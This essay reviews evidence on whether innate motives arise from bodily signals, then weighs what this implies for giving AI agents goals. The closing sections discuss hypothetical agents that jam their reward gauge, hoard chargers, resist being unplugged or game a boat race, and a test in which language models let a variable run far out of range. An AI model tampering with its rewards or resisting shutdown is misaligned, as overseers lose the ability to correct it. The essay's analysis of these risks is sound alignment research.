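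Adults can partly make up for a missing signal. Mason and colleagues say that Kim's anxieties concern real dangers and uncertainties that come from being unable to feel her skin, and they think these anxieties keep her alert to hazards that other people would notice by touch. She can presumably work out what a burn would do to her, and she has other reasons to avoid one. A person who can't feel pain lacks the most direct motive for avoiding injury, but may still learn to avoid it with enough knowledge and enough other motives.

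### Surviving routes and simulated feelings

Defenders of the bodily-signal view could fairly point out that spinal injuries leave a lot of feedback in place. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. On this view, an injury should therefore weaken some emotions and leave others almost unchanged, which is roughly what researchers have found. But because so much feedback remains, spinal injuries can't provide a decisive test of the view.

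The brain might also learn to simulate the missing signals. Someone whose heart has raced in every frightening situation for 40 years may have learned the connection so well that seeing a lion produces the usual activity in the insula, whatever the heart is doing. This would fit Kulveit's theory, in which the brain constantly predicts the state of the body. It would also explain why losing feedback in adulthood does so little harm.

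*Pain suffering and the self* reports that people born unable to feel pain are still distressed by pictures of injuries. *Walking a fine line* describes brain scans by Danziger and colleagues in which watching someone in pain activated the front of the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, both in these patients and in healthy people. These findings are hard to explain by simulation. If simulation is the explanation, people who have lacked a signal since birth should be worse off because they never had a chance to learn what it was like, so these patients should be unmoved by pain in others.

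The patients can't have been reliving physical pain. They might have been drawing on other kinds of distress, which they do feel, and Byrnes's account of social instincts would allow for this. *Pain suffering and the self* suggests they may instead come to feel the same distress by thinking about what the other person is going through. Either way, they respond to another person's injury without simulating the bodily signal that normally makes injuries matter.

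*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites a 2019 study by Guadagni and colleagues, in which people with these injuries tended to work out other people's emotions by reasoning instead of simulating them. This also raises doubts about whether simulation makes up for lost bodily feedback, because if their brains had fully replaced it, they shouldn't have had to change strategy. But simulating someone else's feelings may be a different skill from simulating one's own heartbeat.

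Nobody has ever grown up without any interoception, and a baby who couldn't sense suffocation, thirst or hunger would be unlikely to survive. Human cases can therefore show whether particular signals are necessary for particular motives, but probably not whether a person with no bodily signals could come to want anything.

### A narrow version and a broad version

Whether the isolation neurons support Kulveit's view depends on what counts as a bodily signal. Like the hunger neurons, they are in the hypothalamus, but they respond mainly to touch.

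In a narrow version of the view, most innate motives reach the learning brain through changes inside the body that the brain senses. These changes can be needs, such as a shortage of water, or reactions, such as a racing heart at the sight of a lion. This version allows an external trigger if the body reacts and the reaction is what teaches the brain. The disc and the cloth tunnel therefore don't refute it by themselves, though they leave the body a smaller role.

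Blocking bodily feedback could refute the hypothesis for a particular motive. Researchers might show a mouse the expanding disc in one of two rooms while preventing signals from its heart, lungs and gut from reaching its brain. If the mouse later avoided that room as strongly as an untreated mouse did, it would have learned to do so without that feedback. Researchers could run the same test by turning on a mouse's isolation neurons instead of showing it the disc.

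Because the claim is about *most* motives, one such result wouldn't refute it. Researchers would need to agree in advance on a list of innate motives and test each one; otherwise, a defender could treat every failure as an exception. If they listed ten and animals could still learn from seven without sensing any change in their bodies, the narrow version would be false.

In the broad version, any signal from the hypothalamus or brainstem counts as bodily, whichever sense triggers it. Kulveit's suggestion that sensory and reward signals may not be sharply distinct leans toward this version. It easily covers the isolation neurons and a circuit that detects expanding shadows, but it also covers almost everything in Byrnes's theory, including the laughter circuit and the rewards for other people's approval. It also makes the experiments on spinal injuries and racing hearts irrelevant, because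 it doesn't require any feedback from the body.

Even in the broad version, the claim that innate motives begin in evolutionarily old control circuits could be false. An innate motive that began in the cortex would be a counterexample. One could arise if the cortex contained an inherited model of "other humans", as Vanessa Kosoy proposes, and attached value to it without help from older regions. Researchers could look for such a motive by disabling the relevant older circuits before an animal could learn from them. If the animal still developed the motive, and they could show that no other old circuit had taken over, the broad version would be wrong about that motive.

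Kulveit's evolutionary argument supports the broad version better than the narrow one, because many of the old control systems probably responded to the outside world as well as to the body.

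## Whether abstract concepts become tied to bodily signals

People care about many things that no innate circuit could detect, such as a debt, a promise or an unfair trial. Kulveit attributes this to the brain learning concepts partly to predict the state of the body, so that useful concepts become tied to bodily signals. Turner asked for evidence that these ties extend to abstract concepts. The evidence is good for food and for threats people have only been told about, weak for gambling odds, and weaker still for moral judgement.

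### A forecast of fullness

The insula is a sensible place to look for these ties because it receives signals about the state of the body. Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (*Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, 2020) recorded neurons there in hungry and thirsty mice. The pattern of activity followed the body's gradual return to normal rather than changes in the mice's behavior. But when a cue for food or water appeared, the pattern briefly jumped to the one seen when the mice had eaten or drunk enough.

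The researchers then turned on hunger or thirst neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that needed nothing. These mice responded to cues by seeking food or water again, while activity in the insula still matched that of a satisfied animal. A cue now pushed the activity *beyond* the satiety pattern. A simple sum gives the same result:

forecast = present state + effect of the expected meal.

Say a hungry mouse is at −10, a full mouse is at 0, and a meal adds 10. The forecast after eating is then 0 for the hungry mouse and 10 for the full one, which would put the full mouse past satiety.

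This is good evidence that the brain connects cues with future states of the body, as Kulveit expects. It gives less support to the idea that a sensed shortage makes the animal act, because the artificially hungry mice looked for food while their insulas registered no shortage. Kulveit could reply that the hunger signal reached another part of the cortex.

The forecasts do help to regulate the body. The preprint *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis* (Litvak, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a burst of activity in the insula just before a meal. The early release of insulin, which Sterling used as an example of allostasis, depends on this burst, and so does the control of glucose and fats afterwards. But these findings concern preparing the body for a meal, which is different from wanting one.

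Brain scans show that the human insula also responds to food cues. According to *Separating Subjective from Objective Food Value in the Human Insula*, scans are too slow to follow the response in detail, and the effect of hunger on it is still unclear.

### Fear of a shock that never comes

People can learn what a cue means from a single sentence. In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), researchers told people one stimulus meant they might get an electric shock and another meant they were safe. The threat stimulus activated the left amygdala more than the safe one. This activation correlated with skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a common measure of fear.

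*Clarifying the Role of the Rostral dmPFC/dACC in Fear/Anxiety* describes a similar experiment in which the announced shocks never came. All the participants said afterwards that they had expected a shock, at least for a while. Their skin responded more to the threat cue than to the safe cue, a difference that chance alone would produce in about two of every thousand experiments.

New instructions can also move the fear to a different cue. In *Verbal instructions override the meaning of facial expressions*, the cues were smiling or angry faces. When the experimenters told participants that a face meant a possible shock, that face made them blink harder at a sudden stimulus, raised their skin conductance and slowed their hearts. A smiling face had as much effect as an angry one. When the experimenters reversed the instructions, the reactions changed to match.

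So a thought can affect the body even when the person has never felt pain with that cue present. A learner that kept one value for each cue and changed it only after an experience would not show this effect, nor would it approach a lever it had always avoided, as the salt-depleted rats did. Byrnes's Thought Assessors could explain this effect, since an assessor that has learned to predict pain should respond to the thought of a shock, whatever prompts that thought.

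This is still a modest abstraction, because a shock happens to the body and the participants presumably knew what pain was like. The sentence only had to connect a face with something they already feared.

### Four decks of cards

Losing money at cards causes no physical injury, so it is a harder test of whether abstract concepts become tied to bodily signals. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that "somatic markers", bodily reactions that the brain has learned to associate with particular situations, help people choose well under uncertainty. *Unconscious knowledge* compares them to gut feelings. In Damasio's theory, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down at the front of the brain, stores the association, and a similar situation later brings back the same kind of emotion.

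Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested this with the Iowa gambling task. Players repeatedly choose cards from four decks and have to find out which decks pay. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives these averages for ten cards:

| Deck | Total result | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$250 | 5 wins, 5 losses |
| B | −$250 | 9 wins, 1 loss |
| C | +$250 | 5 wins, 5 losses |
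| D | +$250 | 9 wins, 1 loss |

The two losing decks are tempting because their individual wins are larger. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* recounts that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reacted to wins and losses when they happened. But they never developed the skin response that would have distinguished the bad decks from the good ones before a choice, and they played badly. This fits Damasio's theory, though the damage could also have impaired the patients' learning and their bodily reactions separately.

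Bechara's group made the stronger claim that healthy players' bodies begin to react before the players know enough to choose well. Maia and McClelland challenged this in 2004. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the exchange that followed over whether emotion or conscious knowledge produces good choices.

*Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) tested whether knowledge or bodily signals come first by measuring players' skin conductance and asking them after every ten cards what they knew. The players did well, and partial knowledge typically began to appear around the 20th card. Their skin responses before a choice did not differ between the decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a task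 in which the odds changed over time, and again found no support for the hypothesis.

Other studies have found a connection. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 of them and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory skin responses and performance. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so the responses account for roughly 5 per cent of the differences in how well people play. Few of the studies in the review reported following standard procedures.

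Another problem is that deck B wins nine times in ten, so a player who is sensitive to how often she loses may like it even though it costs her as much as deck A. Her body could be reacting sensibly to the frequency of losses while the experimenters score her choice as a mistake.

In Damasio's theory, the brain can also reproduce an emotion without the bodily change, through what he calls the "as-if body loop". Results like Fernie and Tunney's therefore don't refute the theory. But if most markers work this way, skin conductance measurements, which provided much of the support for the theory, are poor evidence for them.

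### Disgust and moral judgement

Moral judgement would be a stronger example, because people can condemn acts that don't affect them, but the evidence from experiments on disgust is weak. Psychologists reported that people judged moral offences more harshly after something unrelated had disgusted them, which would suggest that disgust contributed to the condemnation. A meta-analysis and attempts to repeat the experiments found little or no effect.

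Moral values could still have a bodily origin despite these results. People may recognise that their disgust has nothing to do with the offence and ignore it. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports that unrelated disgust affects choices in the Iowa gambling task, perhaps because the players have less other information to use. Still, the disgust experiments were among the few that changed a bodily feeling to see whether an abstract judgement changed too, so their failure removes some of the most direct evidence for Kulveit's claim.

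### Which comes first

Suppose a woman learns that her employer has been cheating its customers. Her stomach tightens, and she decides to resign. The tightness might make the cheating seem bad to her. Or her stomach may tighten because she already minds cheating. An earlier process, such as Byrnes's steering circuits, might instead produce both the tightness and the dislike.

Even a strong correlation between bodily responses and choices fits all of these explanations. So does the earlier example of the fear people feel when they merely think about an armed stranger.

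To test this, researchers would have to change the bodily response without changing the thought. They could tell volunteers that a fictional charity secretly keeps the money it collects, and a week later measure how much they would pay to keep a donation away from it. One group would take drugs that dampen the responses of the heart, gut and skin only while learning about the charity, another would take them only while deciding how much to pay, and a control group would not take them at all.

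| Timing of the drugs | If the bodily response supplies the value | If the value doesn't depend on the response |
|---|---|---|
| While learning | Weak avoidance a week later | Normal avoidance |
| Only while choosing | Weak avoidance, unless the brain can simulate the response | Normal avoidance |

Adults are imperfect subjects for this experiment because they have reacted to cheating all their lives, and their brains might simulate those reactions even during the first session. Very young animals would avoid this problem, but they can't learn about charities. Even a clear result would not show whether the bodily connection had formed through prediction, as Kulveit thinks, or through reward.

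Researchers can also try adding a bodily signal. *The gut and heart's role in reward processing* describes people who felt they were working harder during exercise when false feedback indicated that their hearts were beating fast. This shows that beliefs about the body can change how an activity feels, although effort is a bodily feeling to begin with. Hsueh and colleagues' mice avoided a risky lever more when their hearts raced but treated a safe lever normally. *Cortical circuits linking peripheral inflammation to affective states* cites evidence that feedback from the heart also affects whether a learned fear persists or fades. On present evidence, bodily signals are better at strengthening or prolonging an existing value than at creating a new one.

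### What twin studies can show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Turner's argument must be wrong because genes demonstrably influence people's values, including abstract political and religious ones. He bases this on heritability, the share of the variation among people in a population that genetic differences account for.

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest method,

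heritability = 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins).

Suppose that scores for political conservatism correlate at 0.42 in identical twins and 0.22 in fraternal twins. Heritability is then twice the difference, or 40 per cent. Subtracting this from the identical twins' correlation leaves 2 per cent for growing up in the same family. The other 58 per cent comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

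Those correlations are invented, but 40 per cent is about the heritability Miller cites for political values and the main personality traits. He also cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49 per cent, and the family people grew up in typically made a negligible difference.

These figures also count somewhat against Kulveit's account. He attributes differences in what people want mainly to experience, such as a violent childhood. Children in the same household share much of that experience, so it should make their values more alike than the twin studies suggest. Experiences that siblings don't share may still matter a great deal. Most twin studies also compare people within one culture, so they provide little evidence about how culture shapes values.

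But heritability doesn't measure how much genes are responsible for a trait. Genes give people two feet, yet most of the variation in the number of feet comes from accidents, so its heritability is close to zero. Kosoy's measure of genetic influence had the same problem with traits that everyone shares.

A high figure doesn't show the mechanism either. Byrnes accepts the twin evidence and gives the example of a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing. She never hears such ideas during her sheltered childhood, but likes them when she encounters them as an adult. Her genes have influenced her politics without building a circuit that detects political ideas.

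Alice's case also answers another of Miller's objections. He argued that if genes set up only a few crude rewards at birth, their influence should shrink as people gain experience. Instead, the heritability of many traits rises with age, and for intelligence it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Byrnes expects this because people need time to find the ideas and ways of life that suit their innate rewards.

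Pope replied to Miller that he would have guessed genes explain about half the variation in values. He thinks shard theory conflicts only with extreme genetic determinism. Miller had also argued that if the genome couldn't specify a mature concept, it couldn't specify a mature spine. Pope answered that the specific difficulty is connecting a hardwired circuit to a concept inside a learned world model, which specifying a spine doesn't require.

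Twin studies would be more informative about Kulveit's view if they measured bodily reactions as well as values. For example, if one twin's skin response to threats predicted the other twin's political attitudes better in identical pairs than in fraternal ones, that would suggest that some of the same genes influence both. This would be a reason to look for a bodily route from genes to attitudes, although the genes might affect the skin response and the attitudes separately.

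### Hunger strikes and celibacy

People sometimes starve for a political cause. Ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in 1981, for example. This is surprising if bodily signals are the source of most motives.

The formal models have difficulty with this because hunger keeps growing. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, with drive equal to the square of the deficit, a meal of 5 units is worth 75 at a deficit of 10, 175 at a deficit of 20 and 275 at a deficit of 30. If refusing a meal has a fixed value of 200, the striker will hold out at first and then eat once her deficit passes 22.5. Some strikers do give up, but the model can't explain those who die unless the cause also becomes more valuable to them or hunger stops growing. (Hunger may in fact ease during a long fast.)

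A fixed bell-curve prior has the same problem, since its penalty also grows with the square of the deviation. Van de Cruys and colleagues' answer can explain a hunger striker's death only if the precision of her social expectations stays high enough to outweigh that penalty for weeks, as her body moves further from its expected state. They could suppose that it does, but they would need a way to measure precision independently of whether she ate.

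In Byrnes's model, the thought of eating is also the thought of giving in, and it brings a forecast of what her comrades would think. A crude version is

valence = hunger × forecast of food − forecast of shame.

With hunger at its maximum of 1, a food forecast of 0.9 and a shame forecast of 1.5, eating scores −0.6 and she refuses. The shame forecast needs something to keep it that high. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a learning process that continually adjusts an agent's desires to fit its reward function. If refusing food brought only misery, the wish to refuse should therefore fade, unless an innate reward, such as other people's admiration, kept supporting it.

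Shard theorists can say that the hunger striker has come to value her cause, and that this value is now stronger than her hunger. This is plausible, but they could explain any motive that overrides another in the same way.

Kulveit's view is about most goals and doesn't require that hunger always win, so none of this refutes it. The striker's loyalty might depend on the body, for instance if the thought of betraying her friends makes her feel sick. But we would still need to know whether the sick feeling keeps her loyal or results from her loyalty.

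Celibacy is a different sort of test, because the vow may have to last 50 years but going without sex never becomes life-threatening. If evolution has fixed an expectation of sex, the desire should persist, as it does in many people who take such vows. The fixed expectation doesn't explain why people keep their vows. Monastic life may help by removing sexual cues, since a bodily state often needs a cue before it produces a specific want, as it did in the salt-depleted rats. It also offers company and respect, which Byrnes considers innately rewarding.

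Researchers could follow people who have taken vows as their circumstances change. If admiration sustains celibacy, a monk who loses the respect of his community should find the vow harder to keep, even if his beliefs stay the same. If the vow has become a value in its own right, he should keep it about as easily as before. But a believer may also imagine that God approves, and in Byrnes's model imagined approval can be rewarding too.

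## What the views imply for specifying goals in artificial agents

Turner came to the puzzle about the genome by asking how a programmer could make an AI system value trees before it had learned what a tree is. If human genes solved a similar problem, developers might be able to copy the solution, but what they should copy depends on which account of human motivation is right.

### What developers could copy

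On Turner and Pope's account, crude rewards lead people to love their families without any innate circuit having to locate the concept of family. Developers could do something similar without reading the system's world model, by choosing simple rewards and suitable experiences and letting values develop from them. This would avoid the problem with trees. But developers would need to know beforehand which rewards would make a machine care about people, and they can't yet work that out from shard theory.

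On Kulveit's view, a developer could connect the learner to a control system that already works. Suppose a greenhouse controller has kept tomatoes alive for years by regulating temperature and humidity. The developer could feed these two variables to the learner as if they were bodily sensations, and hold its expectations about them fixed. The learner would then have to work out what affects them, such as open doors, heat waves and unpaid electricity bills. The developer would not need to find the learner's concept of a tomato, because the controller's settings already reflect what tomatoes need.

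Byrnes sees two ways to make a brain-like machine safe. Developers could try to directly control what it wants, or work out which circuits produce human social instincts and build a version of those circuits into it. He thinks researchers should pursue both, but he is more optimistic that the second is possible, since such instincts sometimes produce kindness in people.

Developers might even improve on the human drives they copy. Byrnes guesses that jealousy and compassion depend on largely separate circuits, in which case developers could weaken jealousy and strengthen compassion. But a sense of fairness might grow out of the same reactions as jealousy, so a machine without jealousy might not care about fairness. The machine would also need a suitable upbringing, though upbringing alone wouldn't be enough, since a wolf or chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't acquire human values.

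Byrnes's plan depends on reverse engineering the circuits, which nobody has yet done. If researchers understood the circuits only partly, the machine would differ from people in ways the researchers hadn't chosen, and they could no longer predict its behaviour from human behaviour.

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that an AI system has to model human feelings and the bodily states underlying them, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people value. A woman who walks past a bakery may not want bread, or she may want it and think the shop is closed. Asking her doesn't fully solve the problem, because people often report their own preferences badly. Sennesh and Ramstead hope that knowing how feelings arise from the body will narrow the possibilities.

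"Taxis" means moving along a gradient, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. They propose that early brains guided movement through the world this way, and that later ones used the same method to steer the state of the body. In their model the reward signal is

signal = d/dt ln(concentration of the attractive substance).

A worm that moves from a concentration of 1 to 2 receives the same total signal as one that moves from 10 to 20, ln 2 or about 0.69. The signal measures relative improvement, so a worm that stays where it is receives none, however high the concentration. The researchers chose the roundworm *C. elegans* because it hardly learns to connect events over time, so its movements mostly reflect what it senses now.

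Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that the worm is a long way from an AI system that understands people. A model of a human would need, among other things, memory and an understanding of other minds. It would also need to represent what people believe, since a fast heartbeat can come from attraction or from exercise. If people's concern for debts and promises is only loosely connected to their bodies, as the weak evidence on moral judgement suggests, a system that relied on bodily signals would miss much of what people care about.

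### Agents with something to regulate

Engineers have begun to design agents with internal variables. Many of these designs start from Keramati and Gutkin's idea that reward is a fall in drive. Yoshida and colleagues argue that combining this idea with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from reward, lets agents explore on their own and could eventually be useful in robots.

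*Interoceptive machine framework* suggests giving an agent preferred ranges for variables such as available energy, heat and motor strain. The agent is penalized when a variable leaves its range, and a weight, λ, determines how much the penalty counts against the task reward. Suppose a robot would earn 5 points for a delivery but overheat its motors, for a penalty of 2. With λ at 1 it makes the delivery, and with λ at 3 it waits. The agent's condition can also affect how randomly it chooses actions. In a "conservative" version, an agent in poor condition sticks more closely to actions it expects to work.

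In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025), the agent's internal variables, including one called stress, describe how its learning is going. Its "discomfort" is half the squared distance of its internal state from a set point. If stress is the only variable, with a set point of 0.3, a stress level of 0.9 produces a discomfort of 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. The agent responds by learning faster, which should correct whatever mistake caused the stress. This may be a useful way to manage learning, but it doesn't give the agent a goal, so the developer still has to specify one.

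*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) bears more directly on how an agent could care about someone else. Its agents earn reward by returning to their set points, and an agent whose body is in poor shape finds it harder to look after itself. In one condition, called cognitive empathy, an agent also senses its partner's internal state.

Sensing a partner's hunger gives an agent no reason to relieve it unless that hunger affects its own reward. A developer could add the partner's drive to the agent's, multiplied by a weight *k*. Let drive be the square of the deficit, and suppose that the agent is 2 units short of food, its partner is 8 units short, and the agent has one unit to eat or give away:

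- Eating it lowers the agent's own drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3.
- Giving it away lowers the partner's drive from 64 to 49, a reward of 15*k*.

The agent shares the food if *k* is more than 0.2. At 0.1, it eats the food even though it represents its partner's hunger exactly. Byrnes draws the same distinction when he says that sociopaths can answer questions about honour without caring about it.

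### Language models with a full stomach

A large language model, which learns by predicting text, has no body to regulate, but a developer can describe one to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two such models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would keep an imaginary bodily variable in range. At each step, the model read the variable's current value and decided how many potatoes to eat. The variable then changed by a random amount between −5 and +3. The model earned one point per potato and lost none while the variable was within 10 units of its target. Beyond that, it lost ten points for every unit of distance from the target. At 20 units too high, for instance, it lost 200 points a step, far more than it could earn by eating a few potatoes.

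Each model played ten games of 100 steps, and at every step it could see all its earlier choices and rewards. Both models largely succeeded. When they had to regulate two independent variables, A and B, both sometimes pushed one of them far past its target. This was GPT-4o mini's most extreme run:

| Step | Amount consumed for B | B's distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
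| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

At step 99, the 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess was about 110,000. In the steps Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from this run, A was never more than 10 units from its target, so the model could still regulate one variable while the other rose out of control. In another run, the model handled both variables well for 41 steps before B began to rise.

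The models also had trouble with a task that had no upper limits. They could divide ten units per step between two stores, and each further unit in a store added less reward than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first store from step 11 onwards. By the end, the first store held 1,076 units and the second held 154. Under the paper's reward rule, another ten units would have added about 0.9 points in the first store and 6.3 in the second. Telling the models that balancing the stores was beneficial improved their performance, but some runs still failed in the same way.

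Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe patterns and don't report average scores, so it is hard to know how common these failures were. They did most of the work in early 2025 with small models, which much more capable ones have since replaced. The results are a reason to run the test on newer models, but they don't show that those models would fail it.

The models may have been copying their own earlier choices. After a model has consumed 15, 20, 25 and 30 units, the most natural continuation is 35. Or training may have given them a general habit of maximising, perhaps because developers often combine several rewards by adding them up. Researchers could compare these explanations by hiding the history. The current values are enough to play well, so a model that was only copying its earlier choices should improve, while one with a habit of maximising should still overshoot.

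This experiment suggests that describing a set point to a learner isn't always enough to make it regulate the variable. It doesn't test homeostatic reinforcement learning, because the models only read about the points and were never trained with them. A very simple rule, "consume whatever is missing and otherwise wait", would have kept both variables near their targets, which gives some support to Kulveit's idea of leaving regulation to an existing control system.

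### A robot that likes to be 80 per cent charged

Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that an animal has no reason to maximise a homeostatic variable, because too much of it is harmful too. This makes set points attractive to people who worry about machines that pursue a goal without limit. A robot shows what they can and can't prevent. Suppose that its developer wants it to keep its battery near 80 per cent, and each day it pays

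cost = ((charge − 80) / 10)².

The penalty is 0 when the battery is at 80 per cent, 1 at 70, 4 at 60 or 100, and 64 when it is flat. The robot's reward is the penalty with a minus sign, so the highest reward it can get is 0. Once it can stay at 80 per cent, it gains nothing from a bigger battery, whereas a robot that earned a point for every unit of charge it took in could always earn more by getting one.

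At 95 per cent charge, the formula gives the robot a penalty of 2.25, so it might drive in circles just to use up power. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes an alternative that penalises only a shortage, and observes that a sated agent would then have no reason to make itself hungry again. A developer could also copy the potato game and apply no penalty between 70 and 90 per cent. In all three versions, the robot's highest possible reward is 0.

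The trouble starts when the robot can't be certain of staying charged. Say that a charger has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any day, that chargers fail independently, and that the robot spends the day flat if none of them works:

| Chargers | Chance that all fail | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0064 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000064 |

Every extra charger brings the expected reward closer to its maximum of 0. If collecting chargers has no downside and the robot has no other goals, it should keep collecting them without limit. It might also guard the power supply or stop people from borrowing its cables.

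Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that homeostasis suits end goals, such as charge, while diminishing returns suit the things an agent uses to reach them, such as chargers. But the robot still seeks a third charger even though the returns in the table diminish very quickly. It stops only if chargers carry a penalty or it has something better to do. With a penalty of 0.01 a day for each charger, the second is worth having because it saves about 0.63, but the third is not because it saves only 0.0063. The developer would have to set a suitable penalty for every precaution the robot might think of, including ones the developer hasn't thought of.

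Being switched off is another problem. Suppose normal wear gives the robot a penalty of about 1 a day, and the developer's program stops counting once the battery has gone flat for good. Going flat adds a single penalty of 64, while working for a year adds about 365. A robot that minimizes its total penalty without discounting would therefore do best to run its battery down on the first day. The developer could correct this by adding 64 for every day the battery is flat, but the robot would then have a strong reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

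### Jamming the gauge

The robot's software can't observe the battery's charge directly, so it calculates the reward from a gauge, which can be wrong. If the robot is stranded at 30 per cent, it receives a penalty of 25 a day, but it can avoid this penalty by jamming the gauge at 80, at least until the battery dies.

In the potato game, the models could change the bodily readings only by eating or waiting. Pihlakas and Kuriakose treat these readings as part of the environment, outside the model's direct control. A robot with hands and tools could also change its readings by tampering with its sensors.

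The developer may not notice a problem during training, because a robot whose goal is to be charged and one whose goal is for the gauge to read 80 will behave identically as long as neither can reach the gauge. The developer could install a second gauge that measures the energy flowing in and out, and penalise the robot when the two readings don't match. In animals, signals from the gut provide a similar check on the tongue's signals about a meal. A second gauge makes tampering harder, but the robot may learn to tamper with both.

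A fixed expectation doesn't avoid the problem either. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) contrasts active inference with reward-maximising agents, which can exploit flaws in their rewards. But in Wen's formula for choosing plans, the agent's preferences apply to observations, so an agent that prefers to observe a battery reading of 80 can satisfy that preference by jamming the gauge. To rule this out, the agent would need a preference about the battery itself, and somebody would have to connect that preference to the agent's concept of a battery, which is Turner's original problem.

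People can also tamper with their own rewards, most directly by taking drugs, and many choose not to. Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that the genome can't detect when someone is thinking about manipulating their reward signals, so it can't have built in an aversion to that thought. According to shard theory, a mother may refuse heroin because she already cares about her children and can foresee that she would neglect them. If this is right, an agent that learned to value several things in the world before it could reach its reward gauge might leave the gauge alone. A robot that has only ever cared about the gauge's reading would not have that reason to leave it alone.

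Chen and Macosko compare this kind of failure in AI with the human appetite for sugar. Sweetness used to be a good sign of nourishing food, and people who sought it did well. People then learned to refine sugar, and the same appetite now contributes to obesity. Their example from AI is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly and collecting power-ups, because this scored more than finishing the race.

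Saccharin is a closer match for the jammed gauge than sugar, because sugar does supply energy. In Chen and Macosko's other biological example, caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier and the caribou still leave on the old schedule, though they have taken no shortcut. A robot could fail in this way too, without any tampering, if its battery aged and 80 per cent on the gauge no longer meant enough power to get home.

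### What evolution had that developers lack

A genome with no concept of family can reliably produce people who love their families. How much this should encourage developers of artificial agents depends on how closely their situation resembles the genome's.

Turner describes evolution as "dumb" but having "a lot of tries", whereas developers can plan ahead but will have few tries at a very capable system. Selection also acted on each design's effects on the world over many generations. If a drive made animals starve, they left fewer descendants, and nobody had to understand what had gone wrong. Developers can't release thousands of powerful systems to find out which ones are harmless.

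Evolution could also tolerate failures, because a genetic recipe that goes wrong in one person in a hundred can still spread through a population. But if a company trains one model and runs a million copies of it, every copy has that model's faults.

A more specific obstacle to Kulveit's proposal is that no existing controller encodes human welfare. Evolution could build on circuits that already kept animals alive, and a greenhouse controller is a modest equivalent for tomatoes. Economic output and user ratings are easy to measure, but they leave out much of what makes a life go well, and a capable learner could raise them in ways people would hate.

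Human bodies are the nearest thing to such a controller. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention that the readings in their tests could come from another body, such as a person's, and Sennesh and Ramstead want AI systems to model these bodily states. A machine that expected the people around it to be warm, fed and calm would have a goal with some connection to their welfare, but it could also meet that goal by sedating them. Taking the readings from a person's bloodstream instead of the robot's battery would not make them any harder to tamper with.

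An arrangement that works in people might also fail in a more capable mind. Caribou can't change the length of the day, but people learned to refine sugar, which broke the link between sweetness and nourishment. That link held for our ancestors partly because they weren't clever enough to break it. A more capable learner would find more links that it could break.

An artificial agent's concepts could also change. People's values usually survive changes in how they understand the world, but nobody knows whether an agent's values would survive much more radical changes. The agent might come to treat a simulated person as equivalent to a real one, or no longer have a single concept for a person. Byrnes has a similar worry about machines with human social instincts. A machine with ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain would be unlike any person anyone has observed, and he doesn't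 know how its motives would change.

People also disagree about whether evolution succeeded. Humans use contraception and often care more about comfort, status and curiosity than about having as many grandchildren as possible, so evolution did rather badly at making them want to spread their genes. It did much better at making them care about particular other people. This is more encouraging for a developer who only wants a machine to care about people in some recognisable way than for one who needs it to pursue an exact objective.

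### Finding the concept after training

Developers have a large advantage over the genome because they can wait until a model has learned a concept and then look for it. This is possible with language models because they learn most of their concepts from text before developers train them with rewards.

There is good reason to think that language models have the concepts. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that because language reflects the world, a model that gets good at predicting text has to model the world too. They cite research in which language models developed internal models of the world.

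The simplest way to look for a concept is with a probe. A researcher gives the model many sentences about trees and many about other things, and records the activity of its artificial neurons as a list of numbers, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. She then finds weights that separate the two groups:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

If sentences about trees score about 2 and the others about 0, she can treat any score above 1 as a thought about trees. She doesn't need to know in advance where the model would store the concept. Proxy matching does something similar in the brain, using a crude innate detector instead of labelled sentences.

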